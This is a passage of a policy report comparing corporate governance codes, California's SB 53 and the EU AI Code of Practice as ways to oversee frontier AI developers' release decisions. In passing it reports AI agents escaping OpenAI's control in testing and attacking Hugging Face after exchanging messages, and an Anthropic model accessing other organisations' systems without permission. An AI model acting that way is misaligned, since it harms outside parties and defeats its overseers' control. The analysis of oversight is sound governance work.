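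The undertakings specify a body, a decision it can stop and a public official who can go to court. No governance code specifies any of these for the release of an AI model. But the undertakings bind only OpenAI. They exist because OpenAI began as a charity and needed two states not to object to its restructuring, so Bonta could not demand the same from Meta.

The codes are more thorough on how a board gets information and accounts for its actions. The UK Code covers several matters that the California memorandum omits or leaves to the company.

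| Subject | UK Code | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Staff concerns | Staff can report in confidence, and the board reviews the reports and arranges independent investigations | No reporting channel |
| Board performance | A yearly review of the board and its committees, regularly led by an outsider | Yearly training for directors on both boards, but no review |
| Independence | A material business relationship in the past three years counts against a director | The company's board decides |
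| Explanations | The annual report explains any departure from a provision | A yearly public report on progress toward the mission |

A reporting channel might have helped before July. One OpenAI employee said afterwards that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so at least some staff knew the problem was not new. The company may have internal channels of its own, and whistleblower law gives some protection, but the UK provision would require the board itself to review reports made through such a channel. The provision would not necessarily have saved the three researchers' jobs, because it covers concerns that staff raise with the company, and their dispute was about an outside evaluator.

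Outside reviewers could assess whether a committee of a few part-time directors can oversee a company that runs thousands of agents at once. They could also check how quickly safety results reach Kolter and whether he has anyone to analyse them. OpenAI could commission such a review at very little cost and without changing its structure.

The independence test would affect two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince. According to Not For Private Gain, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. If those relationships are material, a board following the UK Code would have to explain why it still considered the two men independent. The board could probably give an acceptable explanation, but investors and the attorneys general could then judge it.

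OpenAI's annual mission report could also include the kind of explanation the codes call for. Not For Private Gain wants it to describe when the committee delayed a model or required safeguards, what the company told the committee about earlier incidents, and what staff the committee has. As with Anthropic's delay, the report could explain the September pause, including whether the committee agreed to restart training.

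## Governance duties in California's and the EU's AI rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's AI Act apply regardless of a developer's history or legal form, unlike OpenAI's undertakings. Governance codes state general duties, such as setting a risk appetite and listening to staff, which both laws tie to catastrophic risk.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

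The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

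Under the act, a fall in share value does not count as damage, so the $1 trillion that shareholders would lose in the release example is irrelevant here, even though it dominates the calculation under ordinary company law. The harm to everyone else is far above the threshold, and the company's own tests make it foreseeable. Its lawyers could still argue that a 1-in-1,000 chance is not "material", or that the model only repeats information people can already find elsewhere, which the act excludes.

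The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers such as MiniMax may be exempt, although an epidemic that one of their models helped start would be just as deadly.

#### The published framework

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its unreleased models from theft. The framework also covers how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in its own work.

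The act requires "internal governance practices" to make sure all this happens but does not specify any. A company with a strong board risk committee and one whose chief executive decides alone could both comply.

The developer also sets its own limit on risk. Suppose its framework rules out any release that adds more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of mass death. Releasing the model in the example would breach the framework, and the attorney general could sue. If the framework only promised that executives would consider the test results, the same release would be lawful. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, although they must publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing a promise.

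The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a ten-thousandth of what the release would earn. Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for it. He might also seek a court order under the unfair-practices law he is using against OpenAI. That law can cover conduct that breaks other statutes.

SB 53 does better than King V on disclosure. The company must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by launch day, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under King V, the public might wait more than a year for less information. But SB 53 lets the company publish the summary at launch, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

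#### Unreleased models, incidents and staff

The act also covers developers' internal use of their models, which the codes mention only in general terms or not at all. Large developers must assess the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They normally send a summary of this assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, and the office keeps it confidential.

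Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have done either. The attack would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

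Employees who assess or manage these risks get more protection than the UK Code offers. A large developer must give them an anonymous reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation and share their reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

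The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. It might therefore not have helped Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that do not sign it must show by other means that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty.

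This resembles "comply or explain", except that the company explains itself to a regulator that can fine it rather than to shareholders who profit from the launch.

By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax were not on the list of signatories.

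#### Responsibility up to the board

The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific than SB 53 about who does what. A company meets its commitment on responsibilities if:

- a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees systemic risk;
- the executives who run research or products are responsible for managing the risk they create;
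- a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors how they manage it;
- someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works.

In the release example, the board would hear about the danger from at least one executive who was not responsible for delivering the launch. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

The board must also monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety testers may compete with research teams for the same chips. King V's practice on internal audit mentions skill and money, which would be enough at most companies.

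Under Provision 2 of the UK Code, the board assesses and monitors the company's culture. The EU chapter suggests signs of a healthy risk culture, such as pay that does not encourage excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company can also promote a healthy culture in other ways.

#### A rule against proceeding

Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold it back, restrict it or improve the safeguards, and then assess it again. Neither King V nor the UK Code has a similar rule for individual products.

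The company decides what risk is acceptable, within limits. For biological weapons, it must define measurable tiers of capability and add a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures in its safeguards. The developer in the release example knows that its safeguards miss some requests, so a safety margin set honestly would count heavily against a launch.

A determined board could still write criteria lenient enough for the model to pass. It would then have to justify them in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A statement that a 1-in-1,000 chance of $20 trillion in harm is acceptable would be harder to defend than King V's declaration that the board "is satisfied". But the chapter accepts estimates in words, so the company could call the harm "unlikely" instead of giving a number.

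The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. Officials might therefore start reading the report after customers have begun using the model.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

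Publicly reported enforcement has been much milder. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The requests followed the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which one of Anthropic's models accessed the systems of three other organisations without permission.

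The two developers had volunteered some documents earlier, but the office wanted more. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers believe the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest during testing, the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its agents, although the voluntary code covers development as well as sale.

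The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight inside the company | The company describes its own arrangements | A board committee or another independent body, under the code's standard arrangement |
| Limit on risk | Set by the company, which must follow its own framework | Set by the company, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five for a serious cyberattack |
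| What members of the public can do | Report a critical safety incident | Complain about a suspected breach |
| Who can punish a breach of the safety rules | California's attorney general | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Any person or organisation can use the public complaint tool, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). As with complaints under the OECD Guidelines, complainants do not need to own shares, but the tool sends complaints to an authority that can order changes.

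The European fine might still not stop a launch. If the developer in the release example had $100 billion of turnover, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, and release would still be worth $6 billion to the company even if a fine was certain. An order to withdraw the model from the EU could cost more, but customers elsewhere could keep using it, and the EU's borders would not stop an epidemic.

Staffing is another limit. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

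### How developers' frameworks score

Both sets of rules rely on documents that companies write about themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 of these documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each document received a score from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and the researchers then weighted the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

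Governance made up a quarter of the total score. It covered who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The table shows six companies' scores overall, for governance and on three of the individual criteria.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
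| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Anthropic led on governance partly because it had a named executive in charge of its safety policy and a trust that received safety reports. OpenAI scored well for its safety committee, but its framework did not mention internal audit. Google DeepMind's governance score was the third lowest of the 12. A newer version of its framework had replaced the names of three safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

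The culture criteria covered leaders' commitment to safety, attention to risk in daily work, and whether staff could speak up. Eight companies scored 10% or less on attention to risk in daily work. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for measures such as regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 90% on speaking up for anonymous reporting and a promise to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise that protection.

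None of the 12 promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The EU chapter partly fills this gap. Its signatories agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally to delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

Zhipu and MiniMax do not appear in the study because they had not published frameworks, although both had promised to do so in Seoul.

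The scores measure written promises, so a company with careful practices and a short framework would score badly. A company could also earn marks for a threshold too high ever to be crossed. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

Some scores are also out of date. The study used a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and in February 2026 the company removed its promise to pause unilaterally. In December 2025 Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework, which the researchers considered less comprehensive than the policy they scored. Legal duties may therefore lead a company to write a less comprehensive document than it would voluntarily.

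A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow good governance practices from other industries now, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

### What researchers want to borrow

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, has made detailed proposals for this kind of borrowing. The table matches four tools with the code or law each most resembles.

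| Tool | How it would work at an AI developer | Closest existing provision |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Staff outside the research and safety teams test whether safety processes work, and report to the board | King V practice 131 |
| Board risk committee | A few non-executive directors examine risk limits and test results in more depth than the full board can | UK Code Provision 25, which allows for a separate risk committee |
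| Three lines of defence | Product teams manage risk, specialists challenge them, and internal audit checks both | King V practice 122, on combined assurance |
| Ethics board | People outside management advise on launches, or approve them | The social and ethics committee in South African company law |

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He accepts that audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors skilled enough to spot problems. The need for skilled auditors is a serious limitation at an AI developer, where few people outside the research teams understand how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

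The three lines of defence address the incentive to underestimate risk. Suppose the product team in the release example put the added chance of catastrophe at 1 in 5,000, and an independent risk team put it at 1 in 1,000. A board that counted harm to outsiders in full would accept a chance of at most 1 in 2,100, so it would release the model on the product team's estimate but not on the risk team's. If the board counted only the company's losses, it would release the model on either estimate.

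A board risk committee has the same limitation. It would give directors more time with the evidence, but they could not determine from that evidence how much weight to give people outside the company. Banks had risk committees and separate lines of defence before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still took disastrous risks.

An ethics board could change the weighting if it had real power. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) covers such a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. A company can easily abandon a board that only advises. In 2019 Google dissolved an external AI advisory council less than two weeks after announcing it, following protests over its membership. The committee at OpenAI's foundation comes much closer to having real power because it can halt a release.

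*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), by Peter Cihon, Schuett and Seth Baum, looks beyond formal bodies to what managers, workers, investors, business partners, campaigners, journalists and governments can each do. One of its cases is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees objected, campaigners and the press took up the issue, and Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract, although no governance code forced it to. A published risk limit could help such a coalition because staff and journalists could point to the promise the company was about to break.

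### Can corporate governance replace public control?

Roberto Tallarita thinks corporate governance cannot be relied on to protect the public from AI risks. In a *Harvard Business Review* article written after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in 2023, he argues that ordinary company law makes directors answer to investors, who profit from taking risks with other people's safety. Unusual structures can give power to directors with a social mission, but the company still needs investors' money and employees' skills. Investors and employees can defeat the board by threatening to leave, as they did at OpenAI. Directors who are independent of investors may also fail to protect the public, because they too can be careless or mistaken.

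The release example supports him. Better audits and committees would give the board a more reliable estimate of the danger, but the company could still gain $9 billion by imposing $20 billion of expected harm on others. Even a perfectly run board also has no control over its rival.

The main reply is that public control would not work without boards, auditors and reporting channels. If a government banned any release that added more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of mass death, its officials would still need the company's test results and honest answers from its staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit could not watch every experiment at every developer. OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. With a working channel to the board, and from there to a regulator, someone might have acted on that warning. According to 高, Brando Benifei,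 who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained after the attack that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

This is a good argument for requiring better corporate governance, but it does not answer Tallarita's objection. Under both SB 53 and the EU code, the company still decides, at least initially, how much danger is acceptable. The EU is closer to public control because the Commission can reject the company's reasoning, but the Commission would still be relying on the company's account of its own model.

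### Making a code binding

Governments and exchanges have several ways to give a voluntary code legal force, and SB 53 already provides one. A large developer must describe how it incorporates recognised standards and industry best practices into its framework, and must then follow the framework. If a developer included King V's practice on internal audit in its framework and later ignored that practice, California could seek a penalty. However, the developer would have to choose to include it.

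A listing rule would apply whether or not a company chose to adopt it. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all trade on Nasdaq, so the exchange could require most of the leading American developers to each publish a limit on catastrophic risk or explain why they had none. The rule would not cover OpenAI until it listed, and the other companies could threaten to move to another exchange, which gives Nasdaq a commercial reason not to adopt one.

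American courts might also object. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's rule that companies should have diverse directors or explain why they did not, holding that it was not sufficiently related to the purposes of federal securities law. A rule about a danger that could destroy the company would be easier to defend as protecting investors, but that defence would better justify disclosing the $1 billion of expected loss to shareholders than the $20 billion of expected harm to everyone else.

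Government contracts could require suppliers to follow a code, including provisions on audit and risk limits. The buyer would need to be a very large customer to stop the release in the example, because the company would rather lose a smaller contract than $9 billion. Procurement might work better for cheaper measures, such as an independent check of the safeguards.

Licensing would be the strongest option. Banks cannot take deposits without a regulator's permission, and in Britain regulators must also approve appointments to a bank's most senior posts. A licensing law for AI could forbid a company to train or release the most capable models until it had a board risk committee, independent auditors and a risk limit that the government accepted. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires such approval.

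If a licence were required, delay would work against the company, because the developer in the release example could not launch while officials were still studying its tests. A shareholder or an OECD complainant, by contrast, has to act before the launch. Licensing also has considerable drawbacks. Officials would need enough expertise to judge the evidence, established developers might shape the licence conditions to keep out competitors, and a rival in another country could release its own model without a licence.
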